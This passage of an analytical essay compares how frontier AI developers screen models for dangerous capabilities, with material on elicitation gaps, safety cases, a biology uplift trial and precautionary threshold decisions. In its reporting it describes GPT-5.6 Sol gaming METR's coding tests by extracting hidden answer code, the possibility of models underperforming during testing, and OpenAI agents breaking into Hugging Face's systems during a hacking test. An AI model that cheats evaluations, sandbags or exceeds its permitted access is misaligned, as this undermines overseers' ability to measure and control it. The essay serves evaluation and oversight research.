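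OpenAI wants its tests to have both high recall and high precision. *Recall* is the share of dangerous models that a test flags, so missed hazards lower it. *Precision* is the share of flagged models that are dangerous, so needless escalations lower it. Suppose 5 models in 100 are dangerous and a screen flags those 5 along with 15 harmless ones. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 25%. That would be a good result for a screen, because deep dives can clear the other 15. When OpenAI can't have both, it should give up precision first, at least in the screening tier.

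The framework also calls for periodic deep dives to validate the scalable evaluations. These could reveal hazards that the evaluations missed, but only if OpenAI included some models whose automated results were reassuring. The company gives no schedule for the deep dives and no method for choosing models. It would also need to check many models, because finding no missed hazards in a handful would prove little.

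OpenAI's framework normally covers a small update or a distilled model only if it shows an unexpectedly large increase in capabilities. But someone has to test the model to notice the increase, and the framework describes no test for this purpose.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets Californian and European law. The framework provides for "light touch" evaluations when OpenAI releases an updated model or has reason to think that a model's risk has materially changed, but OpenAI says only that it "may" run them. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models.

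According to the same document, some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, but passing them doesn't prove that it has. Passing here means doing well on a test of dangerous ability, so it is the worrying result. A model that fails at a necessary step is probably below the threshold, while one that succeeds may still fail at a later step. A NASA screen has the same asymmetry. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. In August 2026, it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical cyber level and continued testing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

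When OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework in May 2026, it said that its older *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that a model now also needs a safety review before it can move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Because these reviews happen at fixed stages rather than depending on a test score, a misleadingly low score can't prevent them.

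### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind assesses new frontier models in detail without screening them first. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), each of these models gets a *critical capability assessment* before its first external release. Evaluators compare the model with the company's main capability thresholds, called *critical capability levels*, and with some lower levels that the company added in April 2026.

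Google can skip the detailed assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, when the release would be acceptable even if the model had reached a critical level. This is close to a bounding analysis, because Google assumes the worst about the model's ability and asks whether the release would still be safe. The answer depends on how well Google can control access rather than on a capability test.

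The screen applies to later versions of a model. After a round of post-training, Google compares the new version with the last one that had a detailed assessment. It considers the model's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. It requires another detailed assessment if two conditions are both met:

1. The new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
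2. Google believes that the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

Comparing each version with the last one assessed in detail prevents small improvements from adding up unnoticed. But because escalation requires both conditions, staff don't have to reassess a greatly improved model in detail if they believe the old safety argument still holds. They may check that belief with short versions of the dangerous-capability tests, but Google doesn't require this. A stricter rule would require a detailed assessment after any material improvement unless those tests gave reassuring results.

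Within the detailed assessment, Google sets *alert thresholds* below the critical levels. They are meant to give warning that a model may reach a critical level before the next detailed assessment. An alert threshold therefore has to allow for progress between assessments. If C is the score at the critical level, g the expected monthly improvement and T the number of months until the next assessment, the alert threshold A should satisfy

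A ≤ C − g × T

Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 80, scores rise by 5 points a month and the next assessment is six months away. The alert threshold should then be no higher than 50. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, Google has to lower the threshold to 20 or hold the next assessment after three months instead of six. The framework allows both, but Google doesn't publish its alert thresholds, so outsiders can't check whether they are low enough.

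When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the model is still far from that level and its risks are acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a detailed assessment has shown that the alert came too early, but Google should then also reconsider the timetable. In the example, raising the alert threshold from 50 to 60 would leave enough room for four months of progress instead of six.

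### Anthropic's numerical triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had something that the other three companies' frameworks lack: published numbers that required a detailed assessment. In a *preliminary assessment*, staff checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had a *comprehensive assessment*. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model's results on automated tests in risk-relevant areas showed an increase of at least four times in *effective compute*. This measure expresses an improvement in performance as the increase in training compute that would have produced it.
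- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation methods had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment. If none of these applied, the model needed no further testing.

As at Google, small improvements counted together. Suppose three successive models each had 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before. No single step would reach the limit, but the combined increase would be 1.6³, or about 4.1 times, so the third model would need a comprehensive assessment.

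Anthropic based the other condition on a fixed time interval because it had no good way to measure improvements from fine-tuning and elicitation. The interval was three months until October 2024, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). The company extended it to six months after finishing one round of tests three days late, saying it wanted to avoid rushed elicitation. The longer interval may improve each assessment, but it also gives a model twice as long to improve between assessments.

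In the online discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic objected that Anthropic had promised preliminary assessments only "routinely", and asked for a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. Someone replied that the policy already required this. The policy did have a six-month trigger, but staff would apply it during the preliminary assessment, for which the policy set no date.

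A fourfold limit is safe only if a model can't go from clearly harmless to dangerous within a fourfold increase. Anthropic had little evidence on this kind of question. Its original policy called for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute, but in October 2024 the company acknowledged that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer. It could not predict such buffers with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts.

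The comprehensive assessment required Anthropic to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold, even after ordinary improvements by users. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold and strengthen its safeguards.

Anthropic used an easier task to rule out a harder one when assessing models for automated research. One threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. The company considered a model below this threshold if it couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This test is logically sound and takes little effort, but it can't clear models that can do the easier task. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had reached the threshold, and its assessments had become more subjective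 than it wanted.

That month Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps revised capability thresholds but no longer has chapters on preliminary and comprehensive assessments. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which describe its models' capabilities, the threats they pose and the safeguards in place. The company says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

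According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a set of online notes, Anthropic must still publish a discussion of the risks if a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the previous report. The notes give no numerical threshold. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, identifies flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle.

Dropping the quick screening tier makes sense if nearly every new model would fail it, but less sense for minor updates, many of which could pass. The new policy allows a partial return to tiers, since Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research may be sensible.

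### How the procedures compare with engineering practice

| Developer | What it screens | What triggers a detailed assessment | What ends an earlier clearance | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Models under EU, California or New York frontier rules, and heavily fine-tuned models | "Frontier capabilities" on general benchmarks, with no published number | At most six months, after which it repeats the screen | Nobody named for escalation; executive officers or their delegates for release |
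| OpenAI (2025 framework) | Frontier models before release, more capable agents, and updates with unexpectedly large gains | A request from the Safety Advisory Group, informed by unpublished indicative thresholds | A significant change in how people can use the model, or an unexpectedly large gain | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision |
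| Google DeepMind | Later versions of frontier models, and sometimes other models | A material improvement that could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk | The same kind of improvement | An unnamed "governance function" for release |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | New and existing models, as needed | Four times the effective compute, or six months of improvements | The same triggers | The numerical rules, or the Responsible Scaling Officer |

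Nuclear engineers publish many of their screening limits, so a reviewer can check whether an analyst applied them. Of the four developers, only Anthropic gave outsiders a comparable number, and it has since replaced the policy that contained it. A company can still hold its staff to an unpublished limit, and OpenAI says it sets its indicative thresholds in advance. But outsiders can't tell whether a company changed such a limit after seeing a result.

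None of the four developers explicitly requires a detailed assessment for models that fall outside the range where its screening tests are valid. Google comes closest, because it normally assesses new frontier models in detail without first relying on a screening test.

A clearance can expire after a fixed time or after a change. A six-month limit catches improvements the developer hasn't noticed, such as a new prompting method discovered by users, but it is too slow for a sudden change, such as a decision to let customers fine-tune a model. A developer would do better to use both rules, as Microsoft partly does by repeating its screen on a schedule and its deeper assessment after material changes.

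All these procedures are weakest in how they assign control over escalation. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the company's governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement. Microsoft names the people who approve a release but not those who decide whether a model has frontier capabilities. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and can make decisions without the group, although the board can overrule those decisions.

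The safeguard that Columbia's engineers lacked would also suit AI developers, who could adopt it without giving up control of releases. A developer could make a detailed assessment automatic whenever a result crosses a preset limit, and let only people outside the product's chain of command waive it, with written reasons.

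## Can a cheap test of an AI model be shown to be conservative?

An automatic trigger protects people only if dangerous models set it off. NASA's simple re-entry program flags most of the satellites that are dangerous because its simplifications tend to raise the risk estimate. A quick test of an AI model has no such consistent bias. Weak elicitation makes the test understate the model's abilities, but an easy proxy task can make it overstate the danger. A developer has to show which effect is larger before treating a low score as reassuring.

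### Two opposite errors

Suppose evaluators give a model 50 hacking puzzles, with one attempt at each and no tools, and it solves 20%. An attacker who gives the same model a web browser, more time and extra training might get it to solve 40%. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's test score and the score a capable user could get from it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's ability applies only to the configuration tested unless it includes how the testers elicited that ability. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A model may also underperform during testing, which would widen the gap.

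Proxy tasks usually err in the opposite direction and overstate the danger, which is the safe kind of error for a screen. Evaluators can't ask a model to help someone release a virus, so they may ask it to find a mistake in a written laboratory protocol. Finding the mistake is much easier than producing a virus, so a model can score well and still be of little use to an attacker.

Let S be the score on the cheap test and G the elicitation gap, so that a capable attacker could reach S + G. Let D be the *danger level*, the lowest score that any model able to cause the real harm would get with full elicitation. The developer can safely clear a model if

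S + G < D

An easy proxy makes D high, because a model capable of the real harm would score well on it. Suppose a developer clears every model that scores below 50%, and any truly dangerous model would score at least 70% with full elicitation. If the test understates that score by 15 points, a dangerous model still scores at least 55% and is not cleared. If the test understates it by 30 points, a dangerous model can score 40% and be cleared.

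Nobody can tell from the test questions which situation applies. Evaluators can measure G by testing the same model twice, once quickly and once with much more effort. D is harder to measure because they have to connect test scores with harm outside the test.

A proxy task can also be harder than the part of the attack that the model needs to do. If evaluators test a model working alone, it may fail at a step that a human partner could easily do. The model would then score badly but still be useful to that person.

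### The inability argument

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The simplest safety case for an AI model is the *inability argument*, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as the claim that a system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. A developer who clears a model because of a low score is relying on this argument, even if no one has written it down.

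Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out the argument for cyberattacks. In simplified form, the developer has to do the following:

1. Identify the easiest ways in which the model could enable serious harm. One example is a technically skilled person without security expertise who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. If the model can't help with the easiest attacks, it is unlikely to help with harder ones.
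2. Choose proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use *capture-the-flag* puzzles, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system.
3. Set a threshold, such as the score a cybersecurity apprentice would get without the model.
4. Show that the non-expert can't reach that score with the model's help. The developer should also test software agents built on the model, because these may be more capable than a person typing questions into it.
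5. Show that the evaluators elicited the model's abilities well enough for the attacker in question.

The argument depends on two assumptions. The proxy tasks must be easier than the real attack, so that a model that fails them would also fail at the attack, and the elicitation gap must be smaller than the margin this difference in difficulty provides.

Goemans and colleagues point out several ways the argument can fail. Commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly. Separate scores for finding flaws and exploiting them may not show what the model can do when it combines the two skills. The template also treats each claim as true or false, though they suggest that future versions could assign probabilities. Suppose an argument needs five independent claims and the developer is 95% confident in each. The chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%,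 which is poor assurance against a catastrophe.

They want evaluators to keep improving the prompts, tools and training until further effort brings little benefit. Even then, a hostile government might have better training data, such as a secret collection of software flaws. They therefore suggest setting conservative capability thresholds, so that a model could improve somewhat after testing without becoming dangerous. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) also recommends testing both at the danger level and within a margin of it. The size of that margin must be based on measurements.

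The inability argument no longer holds once a model does well enough on the proxy tasks. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could no longer rely on this argument for Astra's most serious hacking abilities.

### How much does better elicitation add?

Letting a model work for longer is one way to elicit more from it. At the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model could use millions of tokens per task, summarise its earlier work when it ran short of space, and submit up to 999 answers. The table shows how much the average score rose when they extended the token budget beyond the usual one.

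| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Extended budget, in tokens | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
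| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 on the benchmark's own scale |

The gains differ too much for a single correction to suit every test. A budget 78 times larger added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, while one 625 times larger added almost nothing on HealthBench. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, so reporting it to a decimal place overstates its precision. All these figures are also averages across models, but a safety margin has to cover the models with the largest gaps.

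The gain also depended on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was 15.5 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 when they didn't. Evaluators should therefore give the model the kind of feedback it would get in the dangerous task they are assessing. A hacker often learns at once whether an attack has worked, but someone trying to grow a virus may wait days to find out.

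The researchers counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct. This was generous to the models, because a real user might not know which answer to trust. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

In other respects the study probably understates the gap, because McFadyen and colleagues used simple methods that work on any benchmark and didn't fine-tune the models. They also examined earlier results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag puzzles. All ten were still improving noticeably at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds.

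The gap may also grow as models improve. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped benefiting from extra tokens relatively early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. A margin based on older models could therefore be too narrow for newer ones.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

Fine-tuning matters most for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with expert knowledge and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained one version on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles.

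Fine-tuning substantially raised the model's biology scores. On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The zero measured the model's willingness to answer rather than its knowledge, and adding a margin of 10 or 15 points to that score would not have corrected the mistake. This is why OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests on versions of a model that almost never refuse.

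Fine-tuning made much less difference to hacking. The score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and no other method the researchers tried added more than four points. On longer exercises in simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. The biology gains had come mostly from ending refusals and from web browsing. In the hacking tests, the original model had never refused, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. The model failed mainly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

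Even after fine-tuning, gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's o3 on nearly all of the company's own tests. The two scored about the same on biology tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold for biology and cybersecurity. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model was also below High, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

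This study supports the inability argument better than an ordinary test would, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model's capabilities. Their training data were limited and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used fairly simple tools, and attackers might also make the model more capable by training it on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The comparison with o3 is useful only if OpenAI assessed o3 correctly.

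Evaluators can always try another elicitation method, so it is hard to say how much elicitation is enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that it would be conservative to put in more effort than a likely attacker, but calls this probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. The extra effort seems justified for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw the model if someone later finds a better technique. A developer that offers a model only through its own service can retest it and restrict access.

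A developer should at least state what kind of attacker it assumes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 75% for matching elicitation to the efforts of potential attackers. It asked for more detail on the resources the company assumed attackers would have and how much compute evaluators used for fine-tuning. Without these details, outsiders can't estimate how much of the elicitation gap remains.

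### Do biology benchmarks predict real help?

A developer that knew the elicitation gap exactly would still need to know how a test score relates to real-world risk. In cybersecurity, evaluators can study records of past attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that they have no comparable record for biological attacks, so they depend on experts to judge how much a model would help in attacks that have never happened.

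Laboratory trials can provide some of the missing evidence. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

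Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) with only the internet, a difference far from statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), and nearly every intermediate step was reached by more people in the AI group.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have done anything from reducing the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

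Leading models already outperformed experts on some written biology tests, so these modest results suggest that the tests overstate how much a model helps a novice. The inability argument depends on tests erring in this direction. However, the trial neither confirms nor refutes the benchmarks.

The trial was too small to settle the question. Only nine people completed the core sequence. If AI had truly doubled the odds of completing it, a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. By a standard approximation, raising that chance to 80% would take more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

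Benchmarks also don't predict how much a model will help. A score of 60% on a virology test doesn't imply that novices will succeed twice as often, so there is no prediction to compare with the 1.42. Researchers haven't agreed on how much help would be dangerous either. If the threshold were a tenfold increase in success at a typical task, the result would be reassuring for these models and these users, but if it were a doubling, the result would be inconclusive because the interval includes values above and below two.

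The trial also can't separate the quality of the models from the skill of the people using them. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and more practised users might have got better help. But participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences when participants had to choose materials, and a novice may not recognise these mistakes.

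Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because newer models and better tools could give more help. The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks.

The trial did test expert judgement. Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet-only group would complete the core sequence. They overestimated the AI group's success about fivefold and the internet-only group's nearly twofold. A threshold based on those forecasts would have been too cautious for these participants, but one trial doesn't show that experts usually overestimate risk.

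To validate a benchmark properly, researchers would need to run similar trials with several models and check whether higher-scoring models help novices more. Recording how far each person gets would make the trials more informative, since so few people finish.

### One set of runs, three results

A test score also depends on what evaluators count as a success. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

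METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate changed enormously depending on how it counted the cheating attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
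| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 honestly, fails 30 honestly and cheats on 20. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if evaluators discard those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. The model could have solved between 50 and 70 of the tasks honestly, but nobody knows the exact number. If a score of 60% triggers a detailed assessment, the model avoids one only when cheating counts as failure.

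METR's usual rule is reasonable for a measurement, because a model that copies an answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. But counting cheating as success is the conservative choice for a screen. If the score is still below the trigger, the evaluators don't need to know what the model could have done without cheating. If the score is above it, someone should read the records of the attempts that involved cheating and rerun those tasks with the loopholes closed. Finding a way around a test's restrictions may also be evidence of hacking ability.

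The conservative score would be a poor estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's real time horizon. METR says 270 hours is well beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably, and it considers none of the three results robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and was not far ahead of other leading models. It based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI provided. The judgement may be a good best estimate, but it is not a conservative screen, because a model could depart from the trend.

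### Setting the trigger from paired tests

A developer can estimate the elicitation gap by giving a group of past models both the cheap test and a much more thorough one. For each model, the gap is the thorough score minus the cheap score. The trigger A should then satisfy

A ≤ D − largest gap

Suppose the danger level is 50% and thorough elicitation has raised scores by as much as 15 points. The trigger for detailed analysis should then be no higher than 35%. If it were 40%, a model could pass the screening test with 39% and still reach 54% when used by a capable attacker.

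The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes much the same point about OpenAI. A test that gives a lower bound on ability can support an upper bound if the developer adds a conservative allowance for better elicitation, but the critique found no such allowance in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty into account. It may do so when it sets its indicative thresholds, but the framework doesn't give their values. Wallace and colleagues report one of them, the 80th percentile of expert scores on a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols.

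The trigger should also allow for chance. If a model would answer 35% of questions correctly in the long run, its score on a test of 100 questions has a standard error of

√(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 100) ≈ 4.8 percentage points

To flag such a model 95% of the time, the developer has to lower the trigger by about another 8 points (1.645 × 4.8), to 27%. With 1,000 questions, the developer would have to lower it by only about 2.5 points. A longer test can therefore reduce the number of detailed assessments without weakening the screen.

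A gap measured in points may not apply to models with very different scores. Suppose better elicitation doubles the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) of solving each problem. A score of 5% would rise to about 10%, and 90% to about 95%, but 35% would rise to 52%. If the past models had all scored near the top or bottom of the test, their largest gap would be about 5 points. The developer would then set the trigger at 45%, and a model that scored 35% on the cheap test would pass even though an attacker could raise its score past the danger level. The paired tests should therefore include models that score near the trigger.

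The number of past models matters too. If 20 models have shown no gap above 15 points, the zero-miss bound from nuclear and chemical screening still allows up to 14% of similar models to have a larger gap, at 95% confidence. Many of those would score too low to be dangerous, so not all of them would be missed hazards. But getting the bound below 5% takes 59 models, and few developers have that many to test. With the six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on their main benchmarks, the bound would be 39%, even if those models were a random sample.

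The six models weren't a random sample, and neither is any developer's collection of past models. The six were three successive releases from each of two companies, so they probably shared many strengths and weaknesses. New models may also differ from old ones in ways that affect the gap, as the FrontierMath results suggest. When a model has a new kind of training or access to new tools, the developer should treat it as outside the screen's domain of applicability and assess it in detail, whatever its score.

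Developers can reduce these problems by retesting old models whenever someone discovers a better elicitation method. If the method adds 25 points to last year's models, a 15-point margin is too small and the trigger has to drop to 25%. The developer may then need to reassess models it cleared under the old trigger.

The thorough test must also be extensive enough to show what a model can do. If evaluators had compared a cheap hacking test with one limited to 5 million tokens, they would have missed whatever the models gained between 5 and 50 million. They would then have set the trigger too high, and running more paired tests with the same limit would not have revealed the error.

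Paired tests also can't show that 50% is the right danger level. For hacking, developers can check that figure against how skilled people perform on the same tasks and against known attacks. For biology, they have expert forecasts and one underpowered trial of mid-2025 models. A developer can therefore gather good evidence that its trigger allows for weak elicitation. But the claim that models below the danger level are harmless still depends largely on judgement.

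## What should happen when neither tier can rule a danger out?

A detailed assessment can also end without an answer. Suppose evaluators can only place a model's dangerous ability between a low estimate and a high one. The developer can clear the model if the high estimate is below the capability threshold, and the model has crossed the threshold if the low estimate is above it. If the threshold falls between the two estimates, the assessment can't show whether the model has crossed it, but the developer still has to decide how to protect the model and whether to release it.

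In several such cases since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold. Only the high estimate then matters:

if high estimate ≥ threshold, apply the stricter safeguards

The developer bears the burden of proof, as does a NASA project whose satellite fails the assessment in both re-entry programs. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its policy required the higher standard even for a model that the company had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold.

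### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company couldn't place Claude Opus 4 below the threshold for stronger protections, which was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some proxy tasks, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Its behaviour also worried the experts who probed it for dangerous help, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested.

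None of this showed that Opus 4 could give an attacker significant help. Anthropic was still evaluating that when it released the model, and it observed that determining a model's status takes longer when the model is near a threshold. Evaluators need longer tests to measure a small gap, and they may still disagree about what the score means.

Anthropic did clear Claude Sonnet 4 in the assessment, because that model had improved more modestly. The company also ruled out that Opus 4 needed the next standard up, ASL-4. That left Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which covers both theft and misuse of the model. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file. To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers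 that read each conversation as it happens and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons.

Anthropic had these protections ready because it began work on them after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it had cleared but that had improved on weapons-related tasks. It said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

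ChatGPT agent could browse the web and carry out long tasks. OpenAI rated it High in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, although OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. It explained the rating in the agent's *system card*, a developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards.

The automated test results were not alarming. The agent did no better than earlier models on virology, and although it had the best score on a test of laboratory protocols, it still scored below the median expert. SecureBio found a larger improvement on ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which would favour almost any other model in the comparison.

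Seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but they also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI made its decision because its previous models had already been close to High, and it believed that several small improvements together could take a model over the threshold.

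The rating required safeguards before release, so OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and added a two-tier screen. A fast classifier checks whether any content concerns biology, and if so, a slower reasoning model decides whether the user may see it. As in other tiered systems, the second model never examines content the first one misses. OpenAI also bans users who seek help with biological weapons.

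Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that releasing the agent without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). *Risky Business*, an analysis by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI designed its cybersecurity tests so that the default applied only if a model passed all of them. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that attackers needed three skills in every past incident that did severe harm: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to expand the attack or escape notice. OpenAI had a test for each skill.

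Failing any of the three tests suggested that a model was below High, but passing them all didn't prove it was High, since the simulated networks had no active defenders and real networks are messier. Earlier models had failed at least one test; GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, wasn't consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High and applied the safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), these included safety training, automated monitoring and vetting of users who wanted the advanced capabilities.

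The two models matched on capture-the-flag puzzles. On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and its predecessor 87%. OpenAI ran each of the 34 problems three times, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts, which chance could easily produce. The rating also depended on the simulated network attacks, so those three successes may not have decided it. Still, when a new model barely sets off a trigger, the developer should recheck whether it can still rule out the danger for the previous model.

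A month later, OpenAI applied High cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

### Astra, August to September 2026

The default has greater consequences at OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires safeguards while a model is still in development. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

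On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It published no scores. OpenAI isolated the model's test environments, strengthened the protection of its weights, began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, and paused any activity that didn't yet meet the new controls.

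Under the 2025 framework's stricter rule for a Critical model, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But in August OpenAI was still defining its stricter security requirements while some training and testing of Astra continued. A developer that relies on this default should write the rules for the stricter class before it needs them, as Anthropic largely did for ASL-3.

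OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of how much delay and extra computing the default can involve. On 18 August, many Astra workloads were still on hold. Monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. OpenAI had also stopped one kind of training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run. The default accounts for only some of these delays, because OpenAI was also responding to a July incident that did not involve Astra, in which OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

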